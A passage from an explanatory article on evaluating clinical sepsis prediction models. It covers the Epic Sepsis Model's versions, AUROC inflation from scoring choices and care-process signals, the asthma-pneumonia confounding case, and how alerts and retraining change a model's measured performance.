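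Searching the text for the label itself can miss such leaks. *Note2Narr* describes a system of AI agents that expands counselors' brief notes about students into longer narratives for training. Its developers searched the records of 224 students for label codes and exact copies of the labels' wording, and found none. But when they searched for ordinary language, they found the student's true diagnosis and its severity close together in 14 records, and phrases such as "diagnosed with" in 47. These counts show that the conclusion is often in the text, but they don't show whether a model uses it. To test that, researchers have to mask the wording and keep the rest of the experiment the same, as the developers set out to do.

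### Why the highest score can favor long stays

Some scoring methods can make a model look better than it is even if its inputs don't reflect clinicians' decisions. For example, a useless model might give every patient a random number each day and be scored on each patient's highest number. A patient with sepsis who stays six days gets six numbers, and a patient without it who stays two days gets two. Each of the eight numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis has the higher maximum six times out of eight. If every pair of patients with and without sepsis were like this, the AUROC would be 0.75.

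In general, if each patient with the outcome has *m* random scores and each of the others has *n*, the AUROC is *m*/(*m* + *n*). With two days of scores for the patients with sepsis and six for the rest, the same useless model would have an AUROC of 0.25. The effect is weaker in practice because a patient's successive scores tend to be similar, so each extra score adds less chance of a high one.

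The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of evaluating the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, using 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model ran silently and produced a score every 15 minutes.

For the encounter-level analysis, they took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score in the whole stay. For the prediction-level analysis, they took every patient's highest score of the previous two hours, hour by hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results:

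| | Encounter level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues partly attribute the difference to length of stay. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, and so had fewer chances of a high score. Length of stay explains less than these figures suggest, because only the eight hours before onset counted for the septic patients. They therefore had at most about 32 scores each, compared with about 19 for a patient who went home after 4.7 hours. A quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed more than 30 hours and had over 120 scores, so they would have had more chances of a high score than the septic patients.

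The mix of patients probably matters more. About half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, and many of them must have been easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. They all count fully in the encounter-level score, but none are included in the comparison at hour 12, when the remaining patients are sicker and harder to tell apart. The encounter-level method also ignores any false alarm that a septic patient triggered more than eight hours before onset.

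Other evaluations found smaller differences than the drop from 0.86 to 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues cite one across four hospital systems in which the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for encounters and from 0.75 to 0.85 for predictions. In another, which adjusted the model to the local patients, the AUROC was 0.89 for encounters and 0.84 for predictions. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hour may partly explain the larger drop.

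Tuttle and colleagues also simulated staff muting the model for eight hours after each alert, a common way to reduce the number of alerts. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the model just when it would have been useful.

### Counting back from the onset

Many researchers test a sepsis model at a fixed time before onset, such as 12 hours. Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset to count back from, so researchers must choose the test time for them in some other way.

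Suppose four patients develop sepsis 18, 20, 24 and 30 hours after admission, and four others go home without sepsis after 48, 60, 72 and 96 hours. Researchers score each patient 12 hours before onset or discharge, which is at hours 6, 8, 12 and 18 for the septic patients and hours 36, 48, 60 and 84 for the others. A model that uses only the time since admission, and gives newer patients a higher risk, ranks all 16 pairs of septic and non-septic patients correctly and has an AUROC of 1. If the researchers compared patients at the same hour of their stays, the model's AUROC would be 0.5.

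Lasko and colleagues describe a similar leak in training data, where septic patients' records often stop at the onset of sepsis while other patients' records run to discharge. A model can then tell the two groups apart by the time since admission, or by signs that a patient is about to leave, such as coming off a ventilator. The *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* found a related fault in seven models, which are meant for use around the time of admission or catheter insertion but rely on the number of days the catheter stayed in, which nobody knows at that point. In one of the studies, that number was 21 for infected patients and 7 for the others.

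Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, tested how much the choice of prediction time matters. They used 19,976 admissions to general wards at a Danish hospital, with blood tests and vital signs from the 12 hours before each prediction as inputs. They trained and tested five algorithms under each of four rules. Two of the algorithms, both built from many decision trees, gave the best score under every rule between them:

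| When the model makes a prediction | AUROC, extra trees | AUROC, XGBoost | Samples without sepsis for each one with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset, or at a random time for patients without sepsis | 0.906 | 0.777 | 15 |
| Every six hours | 0.566 | 0.756 | 750 |
| Every six hours once the patient has some organ dysfunction | 0.593 | 0.747 | 483 |
| Whenever staff make an early-warning assessment | 0.719 | 0.779 | 244 |

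The extra trees model had the highest score, 0.906, but that score is for predictions made exactly 12 hours before sepsis develops, and nobody on a ward knows when that is. The model also linked higher blood oxygen to a higher risk of sepsis, which is wrong. Lauritsen and colleagues conclude that the model with the best statistics has little or no clinical value.

The differences are much smaller in the XGBoost column. Counting back raised that algorithm's score by 0.02 compared with predictions every six hours, and not at all compared with predictions at staff assessments. How much the rule raises a model's score therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. Because Lauritsen and colleagues changed the rule for training as well as for testing, some of the fall in the extra trees column may come from the difficulty of learning from data in which only one sample in 751 was septic.

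In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do and colleagues avoided this complication by changing only how they scored finished models. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV to estimate, every hour, the risk that sepsis would begin within six hours. They then applied it without retraining to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units in Berlin. When they scored every hourly prediction, the AUROC was 0.84 on held-out patients in MIMIC-IV and 0.67 in Berlin. When they instead scored predictions at a fixed six hours before onset, the AUROC rose slightly in MIMIC-IV and fell to 0.61 in Berlin.

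Do and colleagues next repeated the scoring after *onset matching*. They paired each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and used the septic patient's time of onset as the endpoint for both, which removes the advantage of the model that uses only the time since admission. The AUROC changed as follows:

| Scoring method | MIMIC-IV | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Every hourly prediction | −0.06 | Little change |
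| Six hours before onset | −0.14 | Little change |
| Highest score of the stay | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The loss of 0.14 probably arises because, without matching, researchers score patients without sepsis shortly before they leave, when they are stable and easy to recognize as low-risk. The highest-score method gained from matching because, as in the random-number example, the patients without sepsis had more hours before their endpoint and so more chances of a high score by accident. Taking the highest score can therefore make a model look worse or better, depending on which patients contribute more predictions.

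Do and colleagues prefer to score every hourly prediction without matching, since a model on a ward also runs during a patient's last calm hours. This is reasonable for estimating how many alarms the staff will get. At a threshold that caught 80% of the cases, the model would have sounded about one alarm every four hours for a patient without sepsis in MIMIC-IV, and more than one every two hours in Berlin. The matched score is better for judging whether the model can recognize early sepsis, because ranking a patient who is about to go home below one who is getting sicker is easy.

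### Separating the scoring from the clinicians' signals

The random-number model scored 0.75 without any information about patients or clinicians. A large gap between the scores from two methods, such as 0.86 and 0.62, therefore doesn't show that a model relies on what clinicians do.

Scoring every prediction doesn't remove care-process signals either. In the ward example, the doctor ordered cultures at 1:00 and the record met the criteria for sepsis at 5:00. If a model runs on the hour and should warn within the six hours before onset, it has six chances, from 11:00 to 4:00. The predictions at 2:00, 3:00 and 4:00 can all use the culture order, and correct warnings at those times still count toward its score. In the preprint from Boston, sepsis was defined as starting only once the record showed a culture order, an antibiotic order and worse vital signs or mental state, so the first of these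 orders could easily come before the recorded onset. The median lead time there was just two hours.

Researchers can separate the two effects by changing one thing at a time. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers the four hospital systems whose scores Tuttle and colleagues cite. Scoring each prediction instead of each encounter lowered the range of AUROCs by about 0.07, while comparing the model with the time clinicians recognized sepsis lowered it by only 0.02. In those hospitals, the scoring method apparently mattered more than clinicians' earlier recognition. But the 0.02 doesn't fully measure the model's reliance on clinicians, because their worry can affect the record before they order anything.

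The choice of prediction times can also be a care-process signal. In the Danish data, a sample taken when staff made an early-warning assessment was about three times as likely to precede sepsis as one taken on a six-hourly schedule, probably because staff assess patients more often when they are worried. A model that runs only at those assessments can't use this to rank patients, because every patient it compares has just been assessed. Its alerts will still be right more often than those of a model that runs on a schedule, because staff have already partly selected the patients at higher risk.

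The fall from 0.84 in Boston to 0.67 in Berlin is harder to split between its causes. For each input, the model had a column showing whether staff had measured it, and Do and colleagues accept that such columns may reflect local habits. But the label also changed. The Berlin data had no cultures, so the researchers counted an infection only if the patient received antibiotics for at least three days. About a quarter of the septic patients in MIMIC-IV didn't receive them for that long. Running the same model in Berlin with the measurement columns neutralized, and scoring it in MIMIC-IV with the Berlin label, would show how much each difference contributed.

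## The Epic Sepsis Model in use: accuracy before and after clinicians act

The Epic Sepsis Model is a good case for separating these causes because researchers have tested it in many hospitals, with several labels and with different rules about which predictions count. It also affects many patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

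Epic released version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and version 2 in November 2022, and results for one version don't carry over to the other. In 2021, Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

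### How Epic built version 1

Epic's developers trained a penalized logistic regression on the records of 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. The penalty keeps the weights small so that they don't fit the quirks of the training patients. Every hospital that bought the model got the same weights. The model outputs a score from 0 to 100, and Epic suggested alerting clinicians at a threshold between 5 and 8.

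The model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A clinician who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so this input is a clear care-process signal.

Clinicians' decisions also shaped the labels used to train the model. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from bills that listed sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In effect, he says, Epic trained the model to find the cases clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed them. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis and nobody billed for it, the training data labeled that patient as not having sepsis.

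### The first outside test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. Their label combined two definitions: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance definition, and one that required a billing code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

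The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The hospital used a threshold of 6, at which the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Of these, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, 67% of the sepsis total.

Wong and colleagues also found that 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor who followed up every alert would therefore have found one septic patient with late treatment for every 38 alerts. Clinicians had treated the other 660 promptly. The alerts can't have prompted that treatment, because the study left out stays in which the model could have alerted staff, as *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later noted. Staff may already have suspected sepsis in some of the 183 as well, since a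 doctor can suspect sepsis and still be slow to treat it.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed at least as many septic patients. The 0.63 would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on a threshold. In September, Epic (2021) also pointed to an independent study that found faster antibiotic treatment with its alerts. That finding is evidence about whether the alerts benefit patients, not about how well the model ranks them.

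Singh said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The hospital, the patients, the label and the onset time all differed between the study and Epic's analysis, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

Kamran and colleagues, who include Singh, say the earlier study based the 0.63 on predictions from before the onset of sepsis, which was often later than the clinician's first order. Nobody had yet tested how the model did before that order. The university's announcement seems to get this cut-off wrong when it says the researchers removed scores from after a clinician had intervened.

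### Stopping at the clinicians' first order

Kamran and colleagues ran that test on 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if they met either the CDC's definition or the one Medicare uses to grade hospitals, and excluded patients who arrived with sepsis.

The study treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a proxy for clinicians recognizing sepsis. In 85% of the septic patients, at least one of these orders came before the record met the criteria for sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four in 47% of them, antibiotics in 24% and blood cultures in 20%. So for most septic patients, a model's warning could come before the official onset but after clinicians had begun to act.

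For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score before a chosen cut-off:

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole stay, including after the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 |
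| Before the first order for lactate or blood cultures | 0.49 |
| Before the first of all four | 0.47 |

Accounts of the study give different numbers because they draw on different rows. The University of Michigan announced 87% for the whole stay, 62% for predictions before the sepsis criteria were met, and 53% for predictions before blood cultures. The paper's main result is the 0.47 in the last row. All four figures are AUROCs, so the 53% is the share of pairs ranked correctly, not the share of septic patients identified.

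At the last cut-off, the model flagged only 20% of septic patients, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, a doctor would have done about as well by choosing patients at random.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is what one would expect if the model relied on clinicians' orders, but it could also have occurred because an earlier cut-off leaves less information about the patient. The septic patients' records held a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders when they met the criteria, compared with 22 at the time of the first treatment indicator. The illness was also less advanced at that point, so pulse and blood pressure may have been closer to normal.

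Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two ways. First, they divided the septic patients into fifths by the number of orders already in the record. In every fifth, Version 1 did worse on predictions made before the first treatment indicator than on those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so having few orders in the record can't be the whole explanation. But the difference was smaller among patients with more orders, which suggests that it is part of the explanation.

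They also built a baseline model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, demographic facts and information from past visits, but no orders:

| | Before the sepsis criteria | Before the first of the four orders | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline never used orders, so most of its 0.09 drop probably reflects less data and an earlier stage of illness. Version 1 lost 0.06 more than the baseline. This difference is the best available estimate of how much Version 1 depended on the clinicians at this step, but it is rough. The baseline may have reflected some clinical suspicion through how often nurses measured vital signs, and it scored barely above chance at the earlier cut-off, so it had little room to fall further.

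Stopping at blood cultures lowered the score most, which is a little evidence that lost hours don't explain the whole drop. Among the patients who had antibiotics, a quarter had them ordered at least 11 hours before they met the criteria; for blood cultures, the equivalent figure was about 5 hours. If only lost hours mattered, stopping at antibiotics should have lowered the score more. Kamran and colleagues suggest that clinicians may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

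The scoring method probably makes the first AUROC in the table too high and the last too low. Septic patients stayed a median of 268 hours, against 86 hours for the others, so over the whole stay they had about three times as many chances of a high score. Before meeting the sepsis criteria they had fewer chances, because half of them met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the scores of patients without sepsis were presumably counted until discharge. If the model had produced random numbers, these median times would give AUROCs of about 0.76 for the whole stay and 0.05 before the criteria were met. Real scores change slowly, so the true effect must be much smaller, but it may be why the last AUROC fell below 0.5.

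### What Epic changed

STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* used company documents to describe the new version of the model. Epic now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own records before using it. It also changed its definition of sepsis onset to a more widely accepted one and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

Version 2 is a different kind of model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It is trained to predict the Sepsis-3 label instead of a billed diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues list its inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications given, procedures and earlier use of the hospital.

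Several of those inputs are still care-process signals, and the Sepsis-3 label still requires a culture and an antibiotic. Local training may even help the model learn how one hospital's doctors work. But it reduces one danger of version 1, in which a hospital with unusual ordering habits had to use weights that Epic had derived from the habits of doctors elsewhere.

### Version 2 in four health systems

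Some of the researchers behind the 2021 study led the 2026 validation of version 2. They followed 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. In each system they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases, which makes the other figures easier to compare:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
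|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median lead over the first order, correct alerts only | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The first order is the earliest one for antibiotics, lactate or a culture of any body fluid. Moving the cut-off back to that order lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. It should have fallen much more if the model relied mainly on clinicians' suspicion, so this is the strongest evidence that version 2 can recognize many septic patients before clinicians visibly act.

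The researchers also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. It scored between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the health system, on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. They report that it did not maintain even moderate performance when they moved the cut-off to the clinicians' first order. Version 2 did well on the same patients with the same cut-off, so an early cut-off does not give every model a low score. This makes version 1's low score in the earlier Michigan study more informative about the model itself.

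The 60% sensitivity overstates the share of septic patients the model caught. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a standard test of the blood cells. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of the septic patients, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. At Emory, the exclusion removed only 10%. The difference depends partly on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood.

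The study can show that the model ranked patients accurately before clinicians acted, but not how it performs on patients whose sepsis clinicians never recognize. The Sepsis-3 label counts those patients as not having sepsis.

False alarms remain a problem. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues also found that the results for version 2 depend heavily on whether it is scored at the encounter level or the prediction level.

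The model performed better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases of sepsis began in the emergency department. Half of the patients without sepsis in those two systems left within about five hours, which probably made the patients easier to rank. The two systems with lower scores included only large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

Staff in all four systems could see version 2's alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotic that later define the patient as septic, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers think any such effect was small, because they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2 and the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts.

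### A silent test with three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running version 2 silently. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The same predictions had an AUROC of 0.89 against the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, 0.94 against Medicare's and 0.85 against the CDC's. Changing only the definition therefore changed the AUROC by as much as 0.09, several times the effect of the clinicians' first order in the four health systems.

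They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *Precision* is another name for positive predictive value, and *recall* for sensitivity. Researchers draw the curve by lowering the alert threshold step by step until the model flags every case, recording the positive predictive value at each level of sensitivity. The AUPRC is roughly the average of those values. A useless model's AUPRC is about equal to the share of patients who have the condition, which was 0.029 for Sepsis-3. Version 2 scored 0.24.

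When Dutta and colleagues counted only the predictions made before an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, neither measure fell for Sepsis-3. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on those orders, because the label almost guaranteed the result. They had set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the qualifying culture or antibiotic, whichever came first, so the ordinary score already left out nearly all later predictions and the new cut-offs had little to remove. For Medicare's definition, whose onset depends on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, the same cut-offs lowered the AUROC slightly.

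The 0.89 is better evidence because it comes from predictions made before the qualifying culture or antibiotic. Version 1 had scored 0.53 before blood cultures at Michigan. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission, while the Michigan patients had all been admitted. A fairer comparison is with patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom version 2 scored 0.75, still well above version 1's score.

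Stopping at the first lactate order instead lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38. The two measures can move in opposite directions without any change in the model's scores if truncation changes which patients are counted.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that a model flags 24 of them along with 176 of the others. Clinicians order a lactate test for 200 patients, including all 30 with sepsis. A researcher who keeps only predictions made before a lactate order may end up dropping the 800 patients who never had one:

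| | All 1,000 patients | The 200 with a lactate order |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Other patients flagged | 176 of 970 | 76 of 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 24% |
| AUROC, using only whether the model flagged the patient | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Dropping the 800 patients removes 100 false alarms and no correct ones, so the positive predictive value doubles. But it also removes 700 patients whom the model correctly did not flag. The remaining patients are more alike, and the AUROC falls.

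Something similar probably happened at Mass General Brigham. Sepsis was present in 18% of the patients whom triage nurses there put in the most urgent category. Without truncation, version 2 scored an AUROC of 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.34 in this group, close to the 0.75 and 0.38 before a lactate order. The drop at the lactate order may therefore mostly reflect a sicker group of patients.

The lactate result could also be partly due to the model's reliance on clinicians. At Michigan, a lactate order was often the first visible sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, so it may be a better proxy for recognition than a culture or an antibiotic. Dutta and colleagues report no significant degradation before clinical recognition under any of the definitions. Their results support this for cultures and antibiotics, apart from the small fall under Medicare's definition, but the cause of the lactate result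 is still unclear. To find out, researchers would have to score the same patients with and without the predictions made after the order.

Even if version 2 relies little on orders, it gives many false alarms. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms, it flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That share, the positive predictive value, never rose above 50%, even at thresholds few patients reached.

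### The pooled average and the children's model

News reports in 2026 still described Epic's sepsis model as weak, sometimes without distinguishing between versions. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers a meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, who combined outside tests of several Epic models. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that the validation in four health systems had tested the current one.

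Epic's objection is fair about version 2, because the search for studies ended in August 2025, before either of the two large evaluations of that version came out. But the 0.65 is still relevant to the organizations that hadn't switched.

Epic sells a separate model for children. According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* tested it on 166,943 emergency visits to eight hospitals and other facilities in New York. The model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. Among Black children, it identified 22% of the cases.

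Epic replied that the researchers had used the Phoenix criteria, a different definition of sepsis from the one its model is based on, and that each hospital validates and configures the model for its own patients. It also cited a study in which children with sepsis received intravenous fluids faster after a hospital system in Atlanta introduced the model.

Poor sensitivity by itself doesn't show that a model has learned a shortcut. The model may miss children because early sepsis is hard to recognize at that age, because it uses a different definition of sepsis, or because a hospital set the threshold too high. If anything, a model that relied only on clinicians' suspicions should catch more than 36% of cases within a day of arrival, since clinicians would have ordered tests for many of those children by then. The low positive predictive value isn't evidence of a shortcut either. Sepsis occurred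 in about one visit in 900, so even if only 3% of alerts are correct, a child who triggers one has roughly 26 times the average risk.

### How much of version 1's failure the shortcut explains

At Michigan, version 1's AUROC was 0.40 lower in the hours before any of the four orders than over the whole stay. Most of that drop, 0.25, came from excluding predictions made after the patient met the sepsis criteria. For those predictions, the model could use antibiotics and other treatment, but it could also use the physical signs of established sepsis, and septic patients had more chances of a high score because they stayed longer. The baseline model has no whole-stay result, so we can't tell how much of the 0.25 came from clinicians' actions.

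The baseline suggests that about 0.06 of the remaining 0.15 came from reliance on clinicians and the rest from having less data at an earlier stage of illness. That reliance therefore explains part of the difference, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that version 1 worked well until researchers removed the doctors' orders.

The model's accuracy was already poor at 0.62, when it could still use most of those orders. Reliance on orders can't easily explain that figure, because an order that signals sepsis should raise the score. The label is a more likely cause, since Epic had trained the model to predict billed sepsis at the time clinicians intervened, and the Michigan researchers tested it on a different outcome. The scoring method also gave patients without sepsis many more chances of a high score.

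Version 1's scores also differed by as much as 0.19 across the four health systems, although the weights and the definition of sepsis were the same. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, in which version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and other long-term illnesses were more common. Some of that variation may come from ordering habits, but much of it could arise because septic patients are harder to pick out on a ward where the other patients are also seriously ill.

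Epic changed the algorithm, the label, the inputs and the training hospitals together in version 2, so it is unclear which changes improved the model. Local training might have contributed more than the reduced weight on antibiotics. A hospital still running version 1 would need to know which changes mattered before repairing the model on its own. Retraining the old model on local records could correct weights that didn't suit the hospital's patients. But if antibiotic orders remained among the inputs, the model would also learn when that hospital's doctors tend to prescribe antibiotics.

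## When treatment changes the outcome and alerts change the treatment

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as an input, so anyone who read the list of inputs could see that it relied on clinicians' decisions. Treatment can also distort a model that doesn't have it as an input, because training links the survival of well-treated patients to the inputs the model does have, such as age or medical history.

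### Asthma and pneumonia

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. They used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died in hospital. They built eight models from 9,847 of these patients, including a logistic regression, a neural network and a system of if-then rules, and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, fewer than 1.5% of the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk died.

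All the patients in the data were inpatients, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and explained that the ideal data would come from sending patients home or to the hospital at random, which would be unethical.

Caruana was one of the 1997 researchers. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that the rule-based system learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The models had 46 facts about each patient, from age to X-ray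 findings, but not whether the patient went to intensive care.

The project's doctors offered this explanation. In the abstract of a talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they say only that hospitals "probably" admitted such patients at once. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, part of their lower risk is a real benefit of arriving early, independent of intensive care.

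The neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural network's handling of asthma too, but they had no way to find out what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

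Caruana and colleagues later analyzed the 14,199 patients with a method that draws a separate risk curve for each input. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients who had no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because doctors seldom order it for people who look well.

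### A correct prediction that would do harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital admits 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom have asthma. It sends all 100 patients with asthma to intensive care, where 5 die. Of the other 900, 99 die. A model trained on these patients predicts a 5% risk of death for those with asthma and 11% for the rest. If the hospital treats next year's patients the same way, both predictions will be right.

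Now suppose that 20 of the 100 patients with asthma would die if they were at home. The hospital adopts a rule that anyone with a predicted risk below 8% can go home. The rule sends home all the patients with asthma and no one else, and 15 more of them die. The model correctly estimated their risk *with intensive care* as 5%, but the hospital used that estimate to decide who would not get intensive care.

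Internal validation would not have revealed the danger, and neither would external validation at a hospital that also sends patients with asthma to intensive care. Freezing the record doesn't help either, because the patient's history of asthma was there from the start. In the lactate example, the model predicted a high risk for patients who worried the clinicians. Here it predicts a low risk for such patients, because the clinicians' worry led to effective treatment.

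Whether this is an error depends on who uses the model. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance, where an insurer needs to predict outcomes under the care patients actually get. He says the model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

### When a successful model seems to fail

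An alert can have the same effect as the intensive care in the pneumonia data. In another invented hospital, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to die. While the model runs silently, 40 of those 100 die, along with 45 of the other 900. Then the hospital turns on the alerts, clinicians treat the flagged patients earlier, and only 10 of them die:

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
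| Deaths among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| AUROC, using only whether the model flagged the patient | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Alerts followed by death | 40% | 10% |

The model has saved 30 lives, but by the usual measures it now looks nearly useless. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might turn it off. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned of this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper among earlier work showing that using a model can lower its measured performance.

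They also suggest that this possibility might help explain results such as the AUROC of 0.63 that Wong and colleagues found for version 1 of the Epic model. It doesn't explain that result well, because the Michigan study left out the stays in which the model could have alerted staff. In general, though, a low AUROC in a hospital where staff see the alerts could mean either that the model predicts poorly or that its alerts led to treatment that prevented the outcome.

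The number of deaths is a better guide, and in the example it fell from 85 to 55. But when a hospital compares one year with the next, deaths may also have fallen because it hired more nurses or admitted healthier patients.

### Retraining on records the model has changed

When a model's performance drops, the standard remedy is to retrain it on recent records. In the invented hospital, a retrained model would estimate a 10% risk of death for patients like the 100 it used to flag. If the threshold for an alert is 20%, the alerts for these patients stop, and deaths return to 40 in every 100.

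In the 2022 preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process with the records of about 130,000 intensive care patients in Boston and New York. They divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated using it in the next. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the label from "died" to "survived", as if clinicians had acted on the alert and saved the patient. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated these steps. After each retraining, they reset the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths.

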